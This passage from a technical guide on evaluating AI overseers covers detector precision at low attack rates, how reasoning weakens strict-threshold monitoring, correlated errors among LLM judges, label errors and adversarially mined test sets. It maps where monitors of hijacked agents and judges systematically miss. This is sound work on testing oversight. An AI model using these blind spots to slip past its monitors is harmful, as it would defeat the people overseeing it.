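where the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, then 1,000 sessions contain 20, of which the detector finds about 15. It also flags about 188 of the other 980, so its precision is 7.6%. On the test set itself, where about half the sessions were attacks, precision at the same threshold was about 80%. Abbasi and colleagues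 looked at eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary ones but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which the benchmark includes because they are easy to mistake for attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

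Two monitors with almost the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates. Abbasi and colleagues tested a published monitoring prompt, AlignmentCheck, on AgentDojo with two language models. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own alert rule, Llama detected 90.0% of hijacked sessions with a false-alarm rate of 17.3%, while Claude detected 88.3% with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude.

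AUROC is still useful early on, when a developer is comparing monitors and has not chosen a threshold. Before accepting a monitor, a tester should ask for its miss rate at a false-alarm rate acceptable in deployment. The threshold should come from separate data, and both rates should be calculated over the units a reviewer has to read, such as whole sessions. The tester can then work out precision from these rates and the base rate expected in use.

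### Upgrades that raise accuracy and miss more

Developers who let an overseer reason before it answers usually check whether its accuracy improves. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy often improves, but that the overseer catches far fewer bad cases at a strict threshold.

Chegini and colleagues had models decide whether a user's prompt or a model's response was unsafe and, in a second task, whether a source text supported an answer. Each model did each task twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. The score for a case was the probability that the model assigned to the word for "bad", such as "Unsafe". To measure accuracy, they set the threshold for flagging a case at 0.5. For the strict test, they raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of good cases, then measured the share of bad cases it still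 caught.

The models included general-purpose language models, models that reason by default (such as QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and models with extra training for the task (such as Lynx-8B). The table gives averages over nine test sets for unsafe text and six for unsupported answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Caught at 1% false alarms, direct | Caught at 1% false alarms, reasoning |
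|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with extra training, unsafe text | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe text | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), unsafe text | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

In the first row, accuracy rises by almost four points, but the miss rate at the strict threshold also rises, from 60% to 86%. This happens because reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In one example, a model at first gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, and 99% by the end of its reasoning. With 1,000 good cases, the limit allows ten false alarms. If more than ten good cases score above 0.99, the threshold has to be set even higher, and every bad case that scores below the threshold gets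 through.

Reasoning can therefore reduce false alarms at the ordinary threshold and still make a strict threshold unworkable. Llama-3-8B without extra training wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of those and added 63 new false alarms. The model made the resulting 453 errors with much more confidence.

The effect of reasoning depends on how strict the limit on false alarms is. When Lynx-8B was allowed 5% false alarms, it caught slightly more with reasoning (60.5%) than without (59.0%). The Llama model in the first row still did worse with reasoning, at 46.0% against 62.6%. Reasoning also helps at the strict limit if it leaves very few false alarms. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes for each case caught 79.2%,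 and on the other sets of unsupported answers the average generally did about as well as the better mode.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using word probabilities. On several test sets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the stated numbers take too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold.

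These models are more than a year old and current ones may behave differently, but the lesson for testing does not depend on the exact figures. After any change to an overseer, a tester should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their miss rates in each slice at the same false-alarm rate. The tester should also read the harmful cases that the old version caught and the new one missed, since a higher average can easily hide a few dozen of them.

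### Judges that share their mistakes

Developers often respond to an unreliable judge by adding another, which helps less the more their misses overlap. If both judges have miss rate p, then

share that both miss = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same actions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models. With that value, two judges that each miss 10% of harmful actions both miss 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 4.5% of them, more than four times the 1% that independence predicts.

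If the correlation between two judges' errors stays the same, assuming independence underestimates their shared misses by a larger factor when the judges are more accurate. If each judge misses 1% of harmful actions, independence predicts that both miss one in 10,000, but with a correlation of 0.39, both miss about 40 in 10,000. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of items, so the correlation between much rarer misses could be higher or lower, but a developer has no reason to assume that it is zero.

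Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

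Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Other things evidently made items hard for the models too, so a tester who picks hard cases by human disagreement alone could miss many of the shared errors.

A common summary of such a panel is its effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) for k judges. Kohli's nine judges, with φ = 0.39, amount to about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) also reports about 2.6 votes, for 21 judge configurations. That panel still did better than any of its members, so correlated judges can be worth combining. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from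 different families, so a judge from a new family is a better addition than a new prompt for the same model.

Even a new model family may not help much if the models are accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. That baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even independent models would often choose them. This effect does not explain why more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

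Shared errors can also distort test results. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as ground truth for the others, less accurate models got scores that were too high, because an answer counted as correct whenever both models made the same mistake. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same developer as the one supplying the answers. A tester who labels cases with a model similar to the overseer will miss the errors the two models share.

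*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a more careful baseline. It compares Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without written reasoning, with three language models that reason first. All four judged outputs against written criteria, and human ratings supplied the correct answers. To estimate how often independent judges would repeat one of Jev's errors, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and correct rating. Across seven sets of graded ratings, the language models repeated 58% to 68% of Jev's errors, compared with the 27% to 54% expected if their errors were independent.

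The three language models repeated 96.0% of the errors that Jev made with most confidence, against 50.3% expected. Human raters had often disagreed on these cases too, so some of the ratings are debatable. Still, confident errors matter most in a common money-saving arrangement, where a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. The stronger judge never sees the confident errors, and here it would have repeated nearly all of them anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such arrangements with Jev as the first judge and the language models, which cost far more to run, as the second. The best arrangement gained only 2.7 points over the most accurate single judge, even with thresholds chosen to suit the test data.

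Judges can share errors simply because they find the same kind of action hard to judge. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are of a hard kind, and each of two judges misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. Each judge then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both judges miss the same 0.1 × 0.64² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 4.2% of harmful actions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. Among the hard actions, both miss the same 41%. Neither the individual judges' average miss rates nor the pair's shows this concentration.

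The check is to run all the judges on the same labelled cases and count how many the combined procedure gets wrong, instead of multiplying the judges' separate error rates. The cases that every judge got wrong are a good place to look for a slice that nobody has labelled. In Kohli's data, about half the confusions on the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from judges seeing a contradiction where people did not.

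## Defining the hard cases and settling their correct answers

A tester can build a test slice from the cases that every judge gets wrong. They can also choose cases by how much harm a wrong verdict would do, how much people disagree about them, how long they take to check, or how unsure the overseer is, or they can plant a known flaw in sound work. Each method selects different cases, so an overseer's tail error rate depends heavily on which one the tester used. The tester also needs the correct verdict on every case, and reference answers are least reliable on the hard ones.

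### Consequence, human difficulty and confidence

To select cases by consequence, a tester needs a severity scale and someone to apply it without seeing the overseer's verdicts. Anthropic's scale rates harm from 0 to 10, while a simpler one records only whether anyone can undo the action. The resulting set of cases doesn't depend on any overseer's verdicts, so it allows a fair comparison between overseers and stays the same when a developer replaces one. It also includes easy but dangerous commands, like those that most of Anthropic's paid testers let through.

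The slice of test cases with severe consequences is usually small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants 150 errors in 30 pieces of work for models to find, and grades 30 of the errors as critical. One extra miss among those 30 raises the miss rate by 3.3 percentage points. Most of the severe cases may also be easy, so a tester should divide them again by difficulty.

Selecting cases by human disagreement requires several independent labels for each one. Some cases on which competent people differ have no single correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that several ratings can be correct when the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. If the tester reduces these ratings to one "gold label", some defensible verdicts will count as errors. This method also misses cases that only models find hard, as Kohli's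 results suggested.

The time people need is a better sign of difficulty in one respect, since a slow case can still have a definite answer. However, some cases are slow only because they are long, and people can be quickly and confidently wrong. Measuring time also takes many hours of work. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked a language model's answers to 319 difficult medical questions and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, one clinician would need about 150 hours for the whole set.

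Selecting cases by the overseer's own confidence is the cheapest method. It needs a score for each verdict but no labels, so it works on live traffic. It finds cases where the overseer's confidence is low but misses its confident errors. The scores may also be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that a judge often gave the same response different ratings on different runs. A case could therefore be selected on one run but not the next. Because the method selects different cases for each overseer, error rates on those cases don't show which of two overseers is better.

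### Items that a panel of judges gets wrong

A tester who has labels can run several judges and keep the items that at least one of them got wrong. Li and colleagues compared a subset chosen this way with one chosen without using the judges' errors. Their method, Conditional Accuracy Profiling, reports how accurately a judge picks the better of two answers under each of eight conditions.

Four conditions concern the flaw in the worse answer, which may be a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relation (such as cause and effect swapped), an overclaim that turns a qualified statement into an absolute one, or an omission, such as a missing warning about who should not take a drug. Three more test whether the judge stays right when the style changes, the worse answer gets longer, or the two answers swap places. The last measures the share of correct verdicts that the judge's explanation supports.

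For the three robustness conditions, the judge has to be right both times. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of items, but the correct verdict in both orders on only 61.0%. A test of consistency alone would also have passed it on the other items where its verdicts matched, about a fifth of the total, even though it was wrong both times.

Li and colleagues ran seven judges on six benchmarks. Only JudgerEva-Standard, which they built for this purpose, supports all eight conditions. It has 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer with one planted error, and a separate GPT-4o call rated how subtle the error was. Those ratings predicted the judges' difficulty only weakly (a correlation of −0.115).

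On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, which left little room for differences to show. Accuracy ranged from 94% to 99% on overclaims and from 86% to 95% on omissions. Li and colleagues therefore made a harder set, Hard-Empirical, from the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. Accuracy on overclaims in this set ranged from 49% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but scored 59.2% on omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored lower overall (80.5%) but higher on omissions (70.5%).

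| Judge | Full set, overall | Full set, omissions | Hard-Empirical, omissions | Hard-Constructed, overall | Hard-Constructed, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% | 59.2% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 93% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% | 61.5% | 71.2% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 56.4% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 95% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 56.7% |
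| GPT-4o | 79% | 94% | 64.1% | 59.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 95% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

Hard-Empirical is circular because the errors of the judges under test determine which items it includes. Suppose a judge on the panel gets 20 of 1,000 items wrong, and the hard set consists of the 100 items that at least one panel member gets wrong. The judge scores 80% on that set. If the tester adds a poor judge that gets 100 other items wrong, the set grows to 200 items and the first judge's score rises to 90%, although its verdicts have not changed. A judge from outside the panel has a different advantage, since the set leaves out any item that only that judge would get wrong.

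The selection also affected which errors the set contains. Fabricated facts make up 62% of Hard-Empirical, and Sonnet did better on those than on any other type, which raises its overall score. Only 39 items are omissions, so the 95% intervals for Sonnet (46% to 72%) and Haiku (56% to 83%) overlap. Li and colleagues selected items using only the original order, in which the correct answer always came first, so the set excludes items that the judges got wrong only when the correct answer came second.

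To avoid the circularity, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to make about 288 items harder without using the judges' errors. Gemini added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one, leaving the planted error in place. This succeeded for 139 items, which form Hard-Constructed. On this set, the gap between Sonnet and Haiku on omissions disappeared. Overall accuracy still did not predict accuracy on omissions, with a correlation of −0.33 across the seven judges.

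Guessing gets about 50%, so GPT-4o-mini's second place on omissions, at 51.7%, is no evidence of skill. More surprisingly, five judges scored between 33% and 38%. They may have detected the minor flaw in the correct answer but missed the omitted condition in the other answer. Some labels could also be wrong, because an answer with a visible flaw may no longer be the better one. An expert would have to read the 30 omission items to find out.

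A judge's profile carries over only partly to the other benchmarks. The judges' ranking on swapped answers was similar across benchmarks (an average correlation of 0.87), but their rankings on content varied more. Sonnet led on JudgerEva, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench-Pro, which adds material meant to bias the judge, Haiku lost an average of 47.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10.9. None of the other benchmarks labels omissions, so the finding about omissions is based entirely on planted errors.

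### Planted flaws and natural ones

A tester who plants a flaw knows where the error is and what kind it is, so they can score the overseer's reason as well as its verdict. The method needs sound work to start from and someone to check that the planted flaw is real. Flaws already in the work can make the scores wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts it as a false alarm when a reviewer finds a genuine error that nobody planted.

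FindTheFlaws is a collection of five data sets with expert-checked errors, some planted and some natural. For one set, GPT-4 inserted errors into worked solutions in mathematics, science and finance, and Recchia and colleagues reviewed every result. They kept 95 of 187 questions, dropping those with mistakes in the original or no reasonable planted error. For a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, experts, most with PhDs, received a flawed draft for each question and revised 165 of the drafts, aiming for errors that would fool a non-expert with internet access. For the programming set, GPT-4 added a subtle bug to each of 325 correct programs, and the researchers kept only those that then failed a test.

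The medical answers contain natural errors, which GPT-4 made while trying to answer correctly. Natural errors also appear in a set of arguments about law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language) that experts labelled sentence by sentence. People found natural errors hard to catch. On the 222 medical questions with reliable labels, a single clinician missed 56% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct ones. When the answer was flawed, the clinician's account of the error matched the reference account only 34% of the time.

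An overseer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. In the published version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same data, and the best one correctly described the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. Another set contained explanations that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, and human programmers did so in 26%. The programmers often disagreed about these explanations, so the low scores may partly reflect problems with the reference answers. A test that scores only the verdict gives an overseer full credit for rejecting a flawed solution because of an imagined error, but the overseer might also reject a sound solution because of an imagined error.

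A planted flaw may be convincing without being typical of real flaws. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs written by a model with bugs written by students. Annotators judged 83.7% of the model's programs to be students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the real ones. But 68% of the model's bugs involved a wrong condition or a wrong boundary, while 28% of the real submissions fit none of the study's named categories. An overseer that learned to spot textbook mistakes would do better on the model's bugs than on real ones.

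Some planted errors are easier for the overseer to find because they read unnaturally. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that human raters judged 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions incoherent with the surrounding sentences. It argues that such clues make the test easier, so reviewers that still fail it must be weak. That inference is reasonable, but a high score on such a test doesn't show that the overseer would find natural errors.

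Planted errors can match natural ones in a narrow task. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication errors that a model had made and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each calculation. Nearly all the natural errors appeared among the artificial ones. However, an agent with access to a company's files can go wrong in many more ways than a model doing multiplication.

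The difficulty of planted flaws also depends on which model wrote them. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the flawed answers for 200 questions, using the same instructions they had given GPT-4o. The two sets received almost the same average subtlety rating, yet every judge did worse on Claude's version in every condition, by 17.8 points on average and by up to 40. The judges' rankings stayed similar except on omissions. A tester can therefore use planted flaws to compare overseers, but shouldn't report the resulting miss rate as the rate to expect in deployment. To estimate the deployment rate, the tester needs to check whether the overseer misses some natural errors, such as incidents from past logs, about as often as planted errors of the same type.

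### Reference answers that are wrong

When a strong model appears to fail a hard question, the reference answer is often wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. The physicists traced 194 of 308 apparent model errors to the benchmarks, mostly to wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions. Another 95 were correct answers that automatic graders had rejected, sometimes because the model had written the same formula differently. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model.

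For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. This kind of audit can find right answers marked wrong but misses wrong answers marked right, so it tends to favour the model. A tester who reviews an overseer's apparent errors should also review a random sample of its apparent successes.

Planting an error doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which test judges. Stronger models are normally more likely to agree with a label, so their method flags an item when the opposite pattern fits the answers better. It flagged 5% of items overall, but 32% of the "Chat-Hard" items in RM-Bench, a benchmark that plants factual errors in chatbot answers. Many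 RM-Bench items pair a very short answer, labelled as better, with a detailed answer that contains the planted error. If the error is small, the detailed answer may still be better.

A strong language model reviewed the labels and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But the method can't distinguish a wrong label from a question that strong models get wrong in the same way, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. A tester who deleted them all could lose the cases that the best judges get wrong. Keeping them all is also a problem, because a judge that is right about a mislabelled item is counted as wrong, and a filter that collects judges' errors therefore collects wrong labels too.

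Recchia and colleagues found that neither of two clinicians chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 medical questions. The clinicians or the official answers may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The researchers left these questions out of their results.

### How label errors change a measured error rate

Suppose an overseer approves or rejects each case. Let e be its true error rate and η (eta) the share of labels that are wrong. The tester records an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, because if both are wrong they agree. If the overseer's errors and the label errors are independent, then

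measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

With e = 1% and η = 5%, the measured error is 0.95% + 4.95% = 5.9%. About five in six of the recorded errors are label errors. Even a perfect overseer would have a measured error of 5%, so no overseer could show that it meets a 1% limit with these labels.

Labels that share an overseer's mistakes flatter it, as in Kim and colleagues' test with model-written answers. Without assuming independence,

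measured error = e + η − 2b

where b is the share of cases on which both are wrong. If all of the overseer's errors fall on mislabelled cases, b is 1% and the measured error is 4%, which is lower than a perfect overseer's 5%. Land and Bikel found one model that might benefit in this way. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score answers, agreed with 78% of the labels that their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmarks' data in training, but they could not confirm this.

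Labelling errors distort measured miss rates most when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the labellers identify all of them but also mark 1% of the 9,900 acceptable actions as harmful. The set labelled harmful then contains 199 actions, 99 of which are acceptable. An overseer that misses 5 of the truly harmful actions and raises no false alarms approves 104 of the 199, so its measured miss rate is 52% although its true miss rate is 5%. Checking the 199 labels again would take little work and remove most of the error.

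### Getting better labels

The simplest remedy is to ask more than one expert. If three experts each mislabel 5% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong in 0.7% of cases. As with panels of models, shared mistakes reduce the gain. Labellers should also work without seeing the overseer's verdict or hearing how reliable the system is. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only about 20% of the questions. One clinician's agreement with the official answers then rose from 46% to 58%.

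When experts disagree, someone with more expertise can settle the case. In the programming set, the two annotators disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 programs, and a university lecturer in computer science decided those. Annotators who called a program wrong also had to supply an input on which it failed, which makes the label much easier for someone else to check. For an agent's action, the equivalent evidence would be the user's instruction that permits or forbids it.

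Later events can settle some cases that experts can't. If a customer complains that the shop's agent deleted the wrong account, the tester learns that the overseer should have blocked the deletion. But nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done, so these outcomes help testers find misses but rarely false alarms. A harmless outcome may also be luck, so a tester should not count an unauthorised deletion as acceptable just because a backup existed.

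Some cases will remain unsettled, and the tester can put them in an "undetermined" class. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions for AI models, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a version that separates uncertain questions from those that reviewers verified or revised. Agent benchmarks need such a class when they don't state what the agent is allowed to do.

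Excluding undetermined cases from the score makes the slice easier. In the surgery arguments, reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences, or 20%, and Recchia and colleagues excluded them all. A tester should report how many cases are undetermined and how much they could change the result. Suppose 20 of a slice's 200 cases are undetermined, and the overseer makes 2 errors on the other 180. Its error rate is 1.1% on the settled cases, but its rate on the whole slice could be from 1% to 11%.

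### Correcting for the labels that remain wrong

If the tester knows how often the labels are wrong, it is possible to correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A model judge marks a large set of outputs as correct or incorrect, and the aim is to estimate θ (theta), the share that are truly correct. Let p be the share that the judge marks as correct, q₁ the chance that it marks a correct output as correct, and q₀ the chance that it marks an incorrect output as incorrect. Since p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

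θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a judge that marks 60% of outputs as correct implies a true share of 50%. The same formula works for testing an overseer, with the overseer's verdicts as the outputs and the labeller as the judge. If the labeller is wrong equally often in both directions, it becomes

e = (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η)

which turns 5.9% back into 1%. But the answer is very sensitive to η. If the tester believes that η is 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate is 2.1%. With a belief of 6%, it falls slightly below zero.

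The tester estimates q₀ and q₁ on a calibration set, a smaller set of cases that trusted experts have also labelled. Both sets contribute to the uncertainty:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of test cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly incorrect and truly correct outputs in the calibration set. With 1,000 test cases, 400 calibration cases and labels that are 95% accurate, an estimated error rate of 1% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.9 percentage points. If the tester instead used only 400 expert-labelled cases from the slice, the margin would be about ±1 point.

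The correction is therefore better suited to averages than to tails. For a labeller with accuracy q in both directions and an unlimited supply of test cases, it is more precise than using the expert labels alone only when

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

At q = 95%, θ has to be between about 6% and 94%. For an overseer that is right 99% of the time, the labeller would have to be right slightly more than 99% of the time.

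The formula also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the test set. The share of correct outputs can differ between the two, which is an advantage over several other corrections. But a labeller's error rates usually change from one slice to another. When Li and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates on their whole benchmark and applied the correction to separate error types, 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on omissions went from 95% to 174%, because those items were easier than the benchmark as a whole. To correct the error rate on a slice, a tester needs expert labels for cases from that slice.

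## Building test sets from the overseer's mistakes

An accurate overseer makes few mistakes, so a tester who labels random cases finds them slowly. If the overseer errs on 1% of cases, the tester has to label about 1,000 to find ten errors. Testers can instead look for errors directly by building an adversarially mined test set, which consists of cases that someone collected or wrote because a particular model gets them wrong. They have built such sets by filtering existing data, paying people to write cases that fool a model, and automating the search. Much of the early work concerned models that answer questions about short texts, but the methods apply to overseers with little change.

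### Filtering an existing set

The simplest filter runs some models on labelled cases and keeps the ones the models get wrong, which is how Li and colleagues made Hard-Empirical. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) instead removes cases that a very simple classifier can get right, because such cases often contain a clue that gives away the answer. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested it more widely in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

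One of their data sets was SNLI, which has about 550,000 training pairs of sentences. As in Kohli's test, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences left clues to the answer in their wording, so a model that read only the second sentence was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

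With the settings for SNLI, AFLite has five steps:

1. Train a language model on a random 10% of the data, then set those cases aside for good. Use the model to turn every other case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Pick 50,000 of the embedded cases at random, train a simple linear classifier on them, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
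3. Give each case a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it. If 58 classifiers trained without a case and 50 of them get it right, its score is 0.86.
4. Remove the 10,000 cases with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining cases, until fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75 or the set shrinks to a chosen minimum size.

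Repeating the filtering matters because removing the most obvious clues changes what the next classifiers learn. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 92.6% on the full data and 62.6% after repeated filtering. When Le Bras and colleagues instead removed the same number of cases in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size.

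Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy cases along with those that contain clues. An overseer's test set filtered this way could lose the plainly dangerous commands that people approve out of habit. The remaining cases are those whose labels a linear classifier can't reliably predict from a particular model's embeddings, and a good overseer may judge many of them correctly.

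### How filtering distorts comparisons

A filtered set is harder, but it may not be fair to every model tested on it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four data sets. They adapted AFLite to train its classifiers only on training data and then remove the test cases those classifiers predicted well. They used each model in turn as the adversary, which supplies the embeddings, and then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

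Stronger adversaries produced harder sets. On MNLI, a data set with the same task as SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Scores fell less on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, perhaps because those were harder for the models to begin with and the simple classifiers could remove fewer cases.

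The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Some of this is noise, because once a filter has pushed every model's accuracy into a range of about 35% to 45%, a few cases can change the order. If 1,000 cases remained, an accuracy of 40% would have a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Models did worse when they served as their own adversary, and noise doesn't explain the drop. All but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places on average, and none rose. The same would happen with overseers. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is 0.39, the average that Kohli measured between judges' errors. A tester collects the actions that the first overseer misses. The first overseer fails on all of them by construction, while the second fails on 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.9 = 45%. If the tester had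 collected the second overseer's misses instead, the two figures would be reversed, although the overseers are equally good.

Filtering also favoured cases whose labels people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each test case in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the less they had agreed on the cases that remained. Some of these cases may be difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several adversaries could reduce the penalty on any one model, but the test set would still favour disputed cases, because every adversary they tried did so.

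### People writing cases against a model

Filtering can find only failures already in the data. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote new ones. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. Other people then labelled the sentences that had fooled the model, and the researchers discarded those whose labels they could not confirm. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data and started another round against it.

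The table shows how much work this took. Its error columns give the share of all submitted sentences that fooled the model, before and after other people checked the labels.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Wikipedia passages) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 (Wikipedia passages) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
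| 3 (several kinds of text) | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3 (Wikipedia passages only) | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |

On Wikipedia passages, people needed more tries to fool each new model than the last, but the time per confirmed error fell slightly between rounds 2 and 3. Checking the apparent errors was essential, because other people failed to confirm 38% of them in round 1 and about half in the later rounds. As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors come from doubtful labels.

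The test sets contained only confirmed errors, so the first-round model, BERT, scored 0% on its own test set despite scoring 91.3% on SNLI. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single version. RoBERTa was still at a disadvantage on the test sets collected against it. The RoBERTa models from round 2 scored 19.3% on that round's test set, well below chance, while BERT, which is normally weaker, scored 32.6% after similar training. Several versions of one model evidently share too many mistakes to be treated as independent models.

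### Automated search

Paying people to find failures is slow, and they tend to look for ones they already have in mind. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases in judges that pick the better of two answers. These biases are features, such as extra length, that lead a judge to favor an answer without making it better.

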